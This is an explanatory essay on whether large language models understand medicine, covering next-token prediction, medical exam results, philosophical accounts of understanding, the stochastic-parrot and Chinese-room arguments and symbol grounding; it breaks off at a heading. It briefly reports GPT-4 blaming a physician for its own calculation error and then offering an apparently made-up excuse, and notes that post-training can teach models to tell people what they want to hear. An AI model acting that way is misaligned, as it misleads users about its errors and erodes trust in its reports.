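# Do large language models understand medicine or only predict plausible text?

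## What does it mean to ask whether a language model understands medicine?

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to answer questions. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on such a model, as do its competitors. These systems answer medical questions at or above the level of many doctors, but people disagree about whether they understand medicine. Some hold the deflationary view that a language model only reproduces patterns in text and understands nothing, however good its answers are. Others think a model could not predict medical text so well without some working grasp of how bodies and diseases behave. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what counts as understanding.

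### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During its main training it goes through real text, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. This is next-token prediction. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually came gives the model's probability for the whole text:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

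The upright bar means "given". The equation holds for any text at all, so everything the model learns has to go into the separate factors. Its error at each position, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

loss at position t = −ln P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Full confidence in the right token costs nothing, and the cost climbs steeply as the probability falls. Take the sentence "Vitamin C deficiency causes scurvy", with one token per word for simplicity and with invented probabilities:

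| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin | C | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Vitamin C | deficiency | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Vitamin C deficiency | causes | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Vitamin C deficiency causes | scurvy | 0.80 | 0.22 |

Given the first word, the rest has a probability of 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.004, and the losses add up to 5.52, which is −ln 0.004. A network at the start of training might give "scurvy" a probability of 0.0001, which is a loss of 9.21 on that token alone. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the network's billions of parameters to lower the loss. Nobody programs in the fact that scurvy is a disease. To produce text, the software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

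The loss on "deficiency" is high because many sensible sentences continue differently after "Vitamin C", and no amount of medical knowledge would bring it near zero. The low loss on "scurvy" does require some medical knowledge, though remembering the phrase would be enough. Remembering a phrase would not be enough to continue a note about a patient no one has written about before, if the note lists her drugs and kidney function and breaks off at "her potassium is now". Much of the debate is about how much more the model brings to such a case.

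### Post-training and written-out reasoning

After learning to predict the next token, a language model goes through post-training. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers do this for medical models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on questions paired with good answers, which come from medical experts or, more cheaply, from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a reward makes the better ones more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences, from another model that grades the answers, or from a check against the answer key. Before these steps, some teams add another round of next-token prediction on medical material, as the developers of EHR-R1 did with 3.5 million patient records.

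After this training, the model's probabilities favor whatever earned the reward and no longer estimate what a human author would have written next. "It just predicts the next word" still describes how the model produces text, one token at a time, but it leaves out much of what the training selected for.

Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer. Each token a model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one, so a model that has written "aldosterone falls" can use it three lines later. Liévin, Hother and colleagues tested this early, in 2022, on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT (*Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, 2024). They added "Let's think step by step", or a medical variant of it, to questions in the style of the US licensing exam. The model answered 46.1% of the questions correctly on average with the cue and 46.0%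 without it.

In the later and more useful part of their study, a medical expert on the team read 50 of the written-out arguments and marked reasoning, recall of facts and reading of the question separately. Of the 34 arguments that ended in a wrong answer, 29 contained a faulty step of reasoning, 25 a gap or error in knowledge, and 17 a misreading, though 20 also contained at least one sound step. The rates mean little now, because there was only one grader and the model is long obsolete. But the exercise did show that a wrong answer can have several causes, and that a single exam score does not identify them.

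Developers have since moved from prompting models for reasoning to rewarding it during training. Ren and colleagues point to AlphaMed, a model trained with simple rule-based rewards on multiple-choice clinical questions. It produced medically sensible reasoning without examples of reasoning to copy.

### How the dispute began

The argument reached medicine in early 2023, through exams. In February, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) reported in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* that ChatGPT performed at or near the passing mark on all three parts of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, with no specialised training. Results were more mixed in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, where ChatGPT scored between 42% and 64.4% depending on the question set, against a passing mark of around 60%.

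In July 2023, *Nature* published *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, by Singhal, Azizi and colleagues at Google. The title makes a strong claim about knowledge, but not about understanding. The team built a benchmark from six existing sets of medical questions and a new set of questions that people search for online. Flan-PaLM, one of the models they tested, scored 67.6% on licensing-style questions, more than 17 points above the previous best, according to *Large language models facilitating modern molecular biology and novel drug development*. In a comparison by Liévin and colleagues, two models from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Med-PaLM 2, scored about 86%, compared with 87% for human experts. By 2026, Ren and colleagues could describe general-purpose models as passing such exams or coming close to expert level, but doing markedly worse on decisions from real hospital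 data. Whether the exam scores show reasoning or only recognition is still in dispute.

*The AI Revolution in Medicine* (Lee, Goldberg and Kohane, April 2023) describes several months of early access to GPT-4. In the third chapter, "The Big Question: Does It 'Understand?'", Peter Lee of Microsoft gives a lengthy account of the case that GPT-4 does not understand. The linguist Noam Chomsky had called ChatGPT "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". Lee's colleague Karmel Allison objected that GPT-4 has no body, so it has never had a fever, unlike the people who read a poem that mentions one.

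Lee then gave GPT-4 puzzles that researchers had published to expose the failures of machines. One asked what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too small." Another asked how to get a sofa onto a roof. A third asked what John thinks when he comes back from school, after Mark has moved his cat from the basket where John left it to a box. GPT-4 handled every puzzle Lee tried. It did worse when Isaac Kohane, a physician and co-author, gave it ten days of data on one patient's salt intake and blood pressure. GPT-4 correctly did not infer that the salt had caused the rise in blood pressure, but it calculated the correlation as 0.88 instead of 0.97. Its replies first suggested that Kohane might have made the mistake, then attributed the error to a term it had not squared. Lee suspected that this explanation was also made up.

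Lee concluded that the tests do not prove that GPT-4 lacks understanding, and left the question open. This does not show that GPT-4 does understand. Some of the test material was also old enough to have been in GPT-4's training data, such as the trophy puzzle, which had circulated in the field for about a decade.

### Four things the word can mean

Lee's tests could not have settled the matter anyway, because some of the objections were about things the tests did not measure. People use "understands medicine" in at least four senses.

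The least demanding standard is performance. By this standard, a system understands medicine if it does what someone who understands medicine would do, across the whole range of cases, including unfamiliar ones. Exams, trials on realistic cases and perturbation tests all provide evidence about this. In a perturbation test, researchers change a question in a way that should make no difference to someone who understands it, and see whether the score drops.

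A doctor who asks whether a student understands heart failure usually wants to know whether the student grasps why, for example, the ankles swell. Behaviour is evidence of this kind of understanding, especially the ability to say what would happen if one thing were different. With a language model, researchers can also look for evidence inside the network. They can search its internal activity for a structure that mirrors how a disease unfolds, alter that structure, and see whether the model's answers change to match.

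The question is also about reference, the relation between words and the things they stand for. When a doctor writes "potassium", the word refers to a substance in a patient's blood. Whether it refers to anything when a model produces it depends on what connects words to things, which is mainly a philosophical question. Experiments can help in limited ways, for instance by showing what changes when a model also takes in scans or laboratory readings.

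The last is experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), some philosophers hold that only someone who has been in chronic pain can have the concept of chronic pain. Others allow that people can learn the concept second-hand but doubt that they can master it. A model's behaviour is weak evidence about whether it has experiences, because it can learn how people describe their pain from patients' writing. Stronger evidence would have to come from theories of what makes any system have experiences, and those are unsettled.

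People can also understand an illness in one of these senses without the other. Most oncologists have never had cancer but still understand tumours. A patient who has had migraines for thirty years knows what they are like but may have no idea why they happen. So even if Allison's point about fever is entirely right, it doesn't settle whether GPT-4 understands why infections raise body temperature.

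### Knowing that and grasping why

ACE inhibitors are common drugs for high blood pressure, and they can raise the level of potassium in the blood. One student may know only this fact, which is useful by itself, while another also knows why it happens. The drugs block the enzyme that makes angiotensin II, a hormone that prompts the adrenal glands to release another hormone, aldosterone. Aldosterone makes the kidneys pass potassium into the urine, so when there is less aldosterone, more potassium stays in the blood.

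Now the doctor adds spironolactone, which blocks the action of aldosterone. The second student can see that potassium will rise further, perhaps enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. The second student can also see that furosemide would push potassium down instead, because it makes the kidneys excrete potassium, while the first student has to look up the effects of both drugs.

Combining an ACE inhibitor with spironolactone is a poor test of a language model, though, because warnings about it are so common in the pharmacology literature that a model could have memorized them. A better test is a rarer case, such as a patient who has no adrenal glands and takes a fixed daily dose of a replacement hormone. In this patient, the ACE inhibitor should lose most of its effect on potassium, because there is no aldosterone left for it to lower. Someone who knows the chain of causes can work this out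 without having read it.

Philosophers have tried to say what the second student has that the first one lacks. Stephen Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* describes a view with roots in Aristotle, on which people who know that something is so come to understand why by learning its cause. Knowing the cause doesn't seem to be enough, though. In a well-known example, a boy hears from a reliable adult that faulty wiring burned the house down, but he has no idea how wiring starts a fire. Grimm's own proposal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is that to understand something is to have something like a map of what depends on what, and to be able to use it to anticipate how changing one thing would change others. The missing adrenal glands are such a change. Alison Hills speaks of cognitive control, the ability to manipulate the link between a fact and its reason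 and so draw new inferences from it. Catherine Elgin also thinks that people show understanding in new cases, as when a mechanic makes sense of an unfamiliar engine. She adds that people can understand something through an account that is partly false, as scientists understand gases through laws that leave things out. The potassium explanation above leaves things out too, so a simplified internal picture of a disease is not enough to show that a model fails to understand it.

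Henk de Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. People are sure they know how pedals drive a bicycle, but they often explain it wrong. A fluent paragraph from a chatbot can give its reader the same feeling, which is a good reason not to treat the feeling as evidence of understanding.

Some philosophers doubt that understanding is anything more than knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argued that it is a kind of knowledge. Kareem Khalifa thinks it is knowledge of a correct explanation, and calls the abilities involved "especially unspecial". Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge takes abilities too, because a driver knows that a light is red only if a green light would have looked different to her. The question was still among the most debated in the field when Morita (2024) took it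 up in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*. This disagreement matters little for testing language models, because even Khalifa agrees that understanding involves abilities, and the abilities are what anyone can test.

Many philosophers think that understanding is harder to pass on by telling than knowledge is. A teacher who understands type 2 diabetes can explain it correctly, and the class may still not see how the facts fit together. If these philosophers are right, a system trained only on other people's sentences could have a great deal of medical knowledge and no understanding. But medical students also learn much of their pathophysiology from other people's sentences. The claim is only that the hearer has to work out how the facts fit together, and whether training makes a network do this is an empirical question.

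### What doctors' own understanding consists of

Psychologists who study medical expertise describe two ways of reaching a diagnosis, one of which is fast recognition. When a woman who flew home from Australia yesterday describes a sudden sharp pain when she breathes in and one swollen calf, an experienced doctor thinks of a clot in the lung before she has finished talking. Researchers explain this with illness scripts, which are compact mental records of who tends to get a disease, what goes wrong in the body, and how its signs and symptoms develop over time. Doctors add detail to these scripts over years of seeing patients, and a new patient brings one to mind.

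Doctors turn to slow analysis when no script fits, or when several do. They draw up a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings, and narrow it. Ren and colleagues, who borrow their scheme from cognitive theories of clinical reasoning, describe a cycle of forming hypotheses from the initial findings, working out what each one predicts and which test would tell them apart, and weighing the results. Pathophysiology, the account of how a disease disturbs the body's normal working, is useful here. Experienced doctors seem to use it little in routine cases and return to it in unusual ones.

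Doctors match patterns for much of the working day, so the complaint that language models only match patterns needs some care. The better question is whether a model has anything besides patterns to rely on when a case is unusual.

The philosopher Somogy Varga argues in *Understanding in Medicine* (2023) that nobody understands a disease without grasping a mechanism for it, meaning the parts and activities that produce the symptoms. Varga uses the example of James Lind, a naval surgeon who in 1747 divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six groups and gave each group a different remedy. The sailors who got oranges and lemons recovered. Lind now knew something that could save lives, but he explained it with the old theory of bodily humours, claiming that damp air blocked the pores of the skin and citrus opened them again. He later began treating patients with lemon juice concentrated by heat,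 which destroys much of the vitamin C. Because he had the wrong mechanism in mind, he had no reason to compare the juice with fresh fruit, and he eventually went back to bloodletting.

Researchers worked out the correct mechanism in the twentieth century. Two enzymes need vitamin C to build sound collagen, the protein that holds tissue together. This explains why scurvy attacks the gums, skin and bones in particular, and shows that its seemingly unrelated symptoms have one cause. Knowing the mechanism also lets people answer questions that Lind could not, such as what boiling does to the cure.

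Varga concedes that a single disease is weak support for a general claim, and that medical understanding of many conditions is still fragmentary. The standard is also hard for people to meet. Many competent doctors prescribe paracetamol for headaches without being able to say how it works, and on Varga's account they do not understand headaches in the full sense. A fair comparison would hold a model and a working doctor to the same standard, at the same level of detail.

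Varga also thinks mechanism is only half of what a clinician needs to understand. Patients rarely report symptoms in textbook order, whereas exams and studies mostly use vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient with the symptoms already sorted. A clinician must understand the patient's own view too. Varga describes a woman of 74 whose large goitre (a swelling of the thyroid gland) is pressing on her windpipe. She will almost certainly die without surgery, but she refuses it because it would leave a scar on her neck. Her doctor can state her reason but can't make sense of it. Then the doctor learns that in her native Sicily a scar there recalls a Mafia practice and marks the bearer as dishonourable, and sees why a sane person might refuse.

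Varga counts this as practical understanding, closer to a skill than to a theory, and thinks it requires the doctor to meet the patient as a fellow agent whose life centers on things worth caring about. It is doubtful that a language model could do that, and the doubt again concerns experience. But the doctor also didn't know what a scar on the neck means in Sicily. Someone has probably written that down, and a system that has read very widely might well have come up with it before the doctor did.

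## Does being trained to predict text rule out understanding?

The simplest argument for the deflationary view starts from how developers train these models:

1. Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token.
2. A system that gets rewards only for predicting text learns only which words tend to go together.
3. Knowing which words go together is not understanding.
4. So a language model does not understand medicine, or anything else.

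The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and few people would say that knowing word patterns alone amounts to understanding. Someone who knew only that "ACE inhibitor" and "high potassium" often share a sentence could not say what the drug would do in a patient without adrenal glands. People disagree about whether training rewards only prediction, and whether prediction can teach only word patterns. The argument also doesn't depend on how well a model performs, so it would apply equally to one that never made a mistake.

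### Stochastic parrots

The slogan for this view, "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means random), comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a language model as stitching together sequences of words from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning". According to the paper, the resulting text is not based on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind.

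Bender and her co-authors relied partly on experiments in which models that had done well on language tests scored lower once researchers removed accidental cues that gave away the answers. The models were BERT and its relatives, which are now very old, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Bender and her co-authors also argued that training text contains only the form of language and not its meaning, but that argument concerns reference rather than prediction. Their most convincing argument is that people interpret text by imagining a writer with beliefs and intentions, so automatically that text without a writer seems meaningful too. This is a good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot understands, though it doesn't show that the impression is wrong.

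People now use the phrase for several claims. Salvaggio (2026), in a line-by-line reading of the passage, takes the phrase to mean systems that produce fluent text without informed intention or accountability. A system could fit that description and still work out what happens to a patient's potassium. Salvaggio finds the passage's denial about the reader the hardest of its denials to accept, because companies use human feedback to fit a model's answers to an imagined reader.

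Emily Bender has also applied the view to medicine. In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (2023), a lecture at a Toronto children's hospital, she said that models only mimic language use, and that checking their output takes so much time and expertise that they are almost never useful when the stakes are high. Her point about checking is serious, but it would hold even if the models understood medicine. In another lecture, covered in the student newspaper The Student Life under the title *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when the output is correct, "that is just by chance". Taken literally, this is false, because guessing on multiple-choice questions with four or five options gives a score of 20% to 25%, far below GPT-4's exam scores. She may have meant that nothing in the model aims at the truth, but the same is true of a thermometer, whose readings are not right by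 chance.

### How medical papers use the claim

Some medical papers from 2026 state as fact that language models don't understand what they write. In *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026) write that outputs come from statistical associations "rather than from true comprehension or situational awareness". They cite other papers for this claim but give no argument. Their practical advice doesn't depend on the claim, because they sort tasks by how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could reverse it, however sophisticated the model is.

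*Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* (Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues, 2026) attributes models' confident wrong answers to "statistical pattern completion" rather than to the kind of reasoning failure a person might have. But if models work by completing patterns, they produce their right answers that way too, so pattern completion can't explain why some answers are wrong.

Fuellen, Jarchow and Põder (2026), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine*, are more careful. They say that a model has no understanding or causal models of disease "in the human sense". But they add that regularities a model extracts by statistical inference cannot be equivalent to using causal theories of disease, which is the point in dispute. One of their examples fits the deflationary view poorly. GPT-4 filled in a standard form for a stroke patient and recorded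 the damage as being in the left hand instead of the brain. Fuellen and colleagues suggest that the model may not have known, or not considered, that the form is meant to record the primary site of damage, and one would explain the same mistake by a trainee in the same way.

### The Chinese room

A much older argument reaches the same conclusion without relying on training. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English that identifies Chinese characters only by their shapes. In a medical version, people outside pass in case notes in Chinese. The person finds the matching rules, copies out the characters they specify and passes the result back. The people outside receive diagnoses as good as an excellent doctor's, but the person inside doesn't know that the notes are about illness.

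The person carries out the whole program and understands nothing, so Searle concludes that carrying out a program is not enough for understanding. He was writing about programs of the 1970s that answered questions about short stories, but he said the same arguments would apply to "any Turing-machine simulation of human mental phenomena", which covers any computer program. The Chinese room is therefore awkward support for the argument from training, because its conclusion doesn't depend on what a program learned to predict. If Searle is right, a program that copied a doctor's brain cell by cell would understand no more than ChatGPT does.

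The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six main replies, including the systems reply, which holds that the person is only one part of the system, as a neuron is of a doctor, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, leave the room and still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the memorised rules would then form a second system in the same head, and that the person's failure to understand Chinese is no evidence about whether that system understands it.

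In the robot reply, the program controls a robot with cameras and arms. Searle thought these would only supply more symbols. In the brain simulator reply, the program copies the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons. Searle objected that this would copy the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce understanding. The combination reply puts all of these together. According to the other minds reply, people judge each other's understanding by behaviour, so they should judge machines the same way. Searle said he was asking what understanding is, not how anyone detects it. The many mansions reply is that engineers may one day build machines with whatever causal powers brains have. Searle could accept that, because he thought brains were machines and objected only to the idea that a program is enough for understanding.

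The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a story that leads people to a conclusion by making the important details hard to imagine. One such detail is scale. A model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion steps of arithmetic for each token, so a person doing one step per second would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token. Intuitions about whether such a process could understand anything are hard to trust.

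The rulebook also needs some structure that represents what depends on what, or it couldn't give the right answer about the patient without adrenal glands and every similar case. Searle's argument doesn't show that the rulebook lacks this structure, though it may show that the person doesn't understand any of it or that the symbols don't refer to anything.

### Why no table could hold every patient

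In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose programmers have written out every sensible typed conversation of up to, say, an hour. The machine finds the conversation so far in its list and types the next stored line. It would seem as intelligent as a person, but it only looks things up, and Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) says that the deflationary view treats language models as real-world approximations of this machine.

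Block needed only the possibility of such a machine, but a real model has to fit into real hardware. Suppose there are 300 findings that a doctor might record, counting symptoms, signs and abnormal test results, and that a patient in hospital has 15 of them. The number of possible combinations is

300! / (15! × 285!) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁴

Most of these could never occur in a living person. If only one in a billion could, that still leaves 7.7 × 10¹⁵. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so a complete table would have to fit about 480 patients into every bit, even without counting ages, doses or the order of events. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) make a similar point about the board game Othello in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. A model trained only on lists of moves usually produced legal moves, although the game has far too many possible positions for it to have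 memorised them.

A model that does well across such a range of patients must therefore generalise, but it could do so in a very shallow way. Suppose someone gives each of the 300 findings a score for each of 500 diseases, then ranks the diseases by adding up the scores for a patient's findings. This takes only 150,000 numbers and produces a list of diagnoses for every possible combination of findings. Doctors use scoring rules like this, and some work well. But the scores don't represent why a disease produces a finding. A rule that predicts higher potassium for anyone on an ACE inhibitor will also predict it for the patient without adrenal glands. Someone who holds the deflationary view can fall back on the claim that models generalise only in this shallow way. Beckmann and Queloz describe a version of this claim, in which models rely on many complex rules of thumb that exploit shallow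 correlations.

### The training goal and what the network learns

The claim that prediction teaches only word patterns assumes that a training goal determines how a network meets it. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that training puts "no direct pressure" on a model to represent the world or the truth, only to find plausible or pleasing continuations, but they point out that a model might come to represent the world as a means to that end. Similarly, some medical students earn their exam marks by cramming and others by working out how the kidney handles salt, and nobody can tell from the marking scheme which method a student used.

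Beckmann and Queloz discuss a phenomenon called grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples but gets new ones wrong for a long time, then abruptly starts getting them right. By several measures, its internal workings usually become simpler too. The training data and goal stay the same throughout, so the goal alone can't determine whether a network memorises examples or learns a rule. Researchers found this in small networks trained on the same few examples over and over, whereas large language models are trained on most of their text far fewer times. Grokking is also not evidence that any model has learned the rules of physiology.

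Some medical neural networks have learned more than their task required. Obuchowicz and colleagues describe networks trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays that also picked up information about the patients' age, sex and smoking, although their training did not reward this. They attribute this to statistical representations, not causal reasoning, and warn that some of the signals may be quirks of the datasets. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network learns only what it is trained to predict.

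### Does good prediction require understanding?

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, have made the stronger claim that predicting text well enough requires understanding what produced it. Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in a March 2023 interview that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". That month, in a conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, he gave the example of a detective novel that breaks off just before the detective names the culprit. Predicting the name requires following the plot. Hinton made the same argument on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023: "You have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately."

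Medical journals publish case reports that resemble the detective novel, holding back the diagnosis until the end. A system that could always predict the diagnosis in reports it had never seen would have to know a great deal about disease. But both men are talking about very good prediction, and real training stops well before prediction is perfect. So it matters how strongly training pushes a model towards understanding a given disease before it stops.

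Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, so the push can be worked out. Suppose that one token in ten million depends on knowing about a particular rare disease, and that the model's probability for those tokens rises from 0.05 to 0.80. The fall in the average loss is

share of tokens × ln(new probability / old probability) = 10⁻⁷ × ln(0.80 / 0.05) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁷

The table compares this with the same improvement on a common disease and with a tiny improvement on the word "the", again with invented numbers:

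| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Probability before | Probability after | Fall in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common disease | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.00028 |
| Rare disease | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.00000028 |
| "the" | 1 in 20 | 0.50 | 0.5000028 | 0.00000028 |

If a model goes from knowing almost nothing about a rare disease to knowing almost everything about it, its average loss falls no more than it would from a change in the sixth decimal place of the probability it assigns to "the". A model can therefore predict text very well overall while knowing almost nothing about the disease.

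Models can still learn something about rare diseases. In ten trillion tokens of training text there would be a million tokens of this kind, and each one that the model gets badly wrong leads to a comparatively large correction. The model may also learn much of what it needs from other text. Knowing how kidneys handle salt helps it predict a huge amount of ordinary medical text, and also applies to a rare kidney disease. Such transfer seems the best way to defend Sutskever's argument in medicine. But the model has to learn whatever is peculiar to the disease from a small number of pages, where memorising a phrase may lower the loss about as much as understanding the mechanism would. Training to predict text therefore favours understanding only weakly in the cases where doctors most need help. Fuellen and colleagues similarly expect more errors on what they call long-tail knowledge, which is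 poorly represented in the training data.

The phrase "underlying reality" has another difficulty. Each token in a medical record comes from a doctor writing about a patient, so good prediction also means reproducing the doctor's mistakes. Bender cites a 2023 study by Omiye and colleagues, who asked four chatbots nine questions, five times each. The questions touched on debunked formulas that adjust medical calculations by race, such as an old one for kidney function. All four chatbots gave some answers that perpetuated race-based medicine. Those models are out of date, but the formulas had been part of real medical writing, and a good predictor of that writing would learn them.

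### Answers that can be checked

The claim that training rewards only prediction was roughly true of GPT-3, but it isn't true of the models people use now. When the reward depends on an answer key, as it did for AlphaMed, a plausible wrong answer gets no reward, even if it is what most people would have written. Developers also choose the questions. If a rare disease makes up one ten-millionth of the text and developers devote one question in a thousand to it, its share of this training is 10,000 times its share of the text.

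Someone who holds the deflationary view can reply that the model now learns which words earn rewards, as well as which words go together. This is possible, because a model can sometimes pick the right option from the way the options are worded. Post-training also does not always reward accuracy. Goldstein and Levinstein say it usually teaches models to tell people what they want to hear. But when the questions are varied and new, and the wording contains no clues to the answer, the right answer depends on the facts of the case, and it is much harder to argue that word patterns alone could earn the reward.

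A related claim is that models can only recombine what they have read. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this, because no training text contains the solution. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. In November 2026, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Searching through enough candidates can turn up a counterexample without much insight, but counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

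Every proof, including those by humans, consists of steps that follow from earlier mathematics, so one could still call this recombination. But if recombination includes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, being able only to recombine is not a reason to think that a system lacks understanding. The results do not show that the same systems understand disease, but they do refute the general claim that a system that began by predicting text can never get beyond what people have already written.

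Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof step by step, so developers can let a model make millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. Much of clinical judgment is open-ended. A patient who gets better after a treatment might have recovered anyway, and nobody finds out what would have happened on a different drug. If a treatment raises survival from 90% to 92%, a trial with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 3,200 patients in each group. A single patient's outcome is therefore very weak evidence of whether the decision was right, and most decisions on a ward are never tested in a trial of their own.

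Other parts of medicine do provide answers to check against. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, and a blood test can check a prediction of the next day's potassium level. Developers can reward a model for getting these right. It is much less clear what they would count as the correct answer for the woman with the goitre, whose best treatment depended on what a scar on her neck meant to her.

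## Can a system that has never met a patient mean anything by medical words?

A blood test can show whether a model predicted a patient's potassium correctly, but the model has only encountered the word "potassium" and the numbers people write next to it, never potassium itself. Other medical words seem even further from its reach. In guarding, the muscles over an inflamed abdominal lining tense when a doctor presses there, and the patient can't relax them. Crepitus is a crackling or grating that an examiner feels under the fingers, for instance where air has leaked under the skin. Medical students read the definitions of these words, then learn them properly by feeling the signs in patients. A language model has only the definitions and whatever else people have written. Grounding is whatever connects a word or an internal state to the thing it is about, and it isn't obvious that a model's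 word "guarding" has any.

### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the symbol grounding problem in 1990, building on the Chinese room. He asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could be "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who looked up "guarding" in it would find the characters for "muscle" and "press", look those up, and find only more characters, without learning what any of them mean. Harnad thought the problem could be solved by tying symbols to representations that come from the senses.

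Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned the problem into an argument about language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M is the set of pairs (e, i) in which e can convey i. Understanding e means recovering i from it. A model trained only on text gets expressions but no intents, so it can't learn the pairs, however much text it trains on.

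Their example is a clever octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two people on separate islands. It learns to predict one person's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. In a medical version, both islanders are doctors. One reports that a companion has a fever and a sore belly, and the octopus replies "Check for guarding" because the other doctor usually answered such reports that way. The doctor checks, finds guarding and acts on it. But even if the octopus could examine ten patients by hand, it could not tell which of them had guarding, because nothing in the signals linked the word to what a doctor feels when pressing on a belly.

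Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would give itself away when it had to say something new and useful, such as how to fight off a bear with two sticks. GPT-2, a model from 2019, responded to that emergency with "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible answers to such questions, so this prediction has held up less well than the claim about picking out the right patient.

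The argument also applies to fewer systems than people often assume. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they exclude systems trained on data that goes beyond form. The models people use now have been through post-training, so the argument may not apply to them. If meaning is defined as a relation between words and intentions, text supplies only the words. Most of the replies reject that definition or deny that the intentions are missing.

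### Meaning as a word's place among other words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that most words do not get their meaning from reference. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" both mean something, although there is no object to point at for the first and nobody has ever seen the second. Their main example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, exist only online or, for intelligent ants, be a scent, and people would still call it a stamp if someone paid for it to have a letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word gets its meaning mainly from how its concept relates to others, such as payment and delivery. Medicine has many words like this. "Contraindication" names no object, and historians of medicine use "black bile" correctly even though the bodily humour it named doesn't exist.

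Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn such roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text, just as astronomers can work out gravity from the movements of the moon. They point to evidence that models trained only on text arrange colour words roughly by how similar the colours are. When researchers showed GPT-3 a few colour names with their numerical codes, it could work out the codes for others. A model could learn the role of "guarding" in the same way, by connecting the word to peritonitis, involuntary tensing and calling a surgeon, and could then use it correctly in any written case.

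However, the same relations among words can fit more than one world. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" in every book ever written. The heart would now be described as on the right, and most people as left-handed, but the books would agree with one another as well as before. So the relations alone can't determine which side of an actual patient "left" refers to, and a surgeon has to know. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises this objection to the role view in general form, arguing that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent and that something else has to connect one of them to the actual world.

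That something may be small. GPT-3 needed only a few examples to connect its colour words to the codes, and pointing to one patient's left hand would settle the other question. Piantadosi and Hill also concede that the octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like, which is part of the role of "coconut". They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. Lacking that part matters much more for "crepitus" than for "justice", because "crepitus" is mainly used to describe how something feels to the touch.

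### Borrowing reference from other people

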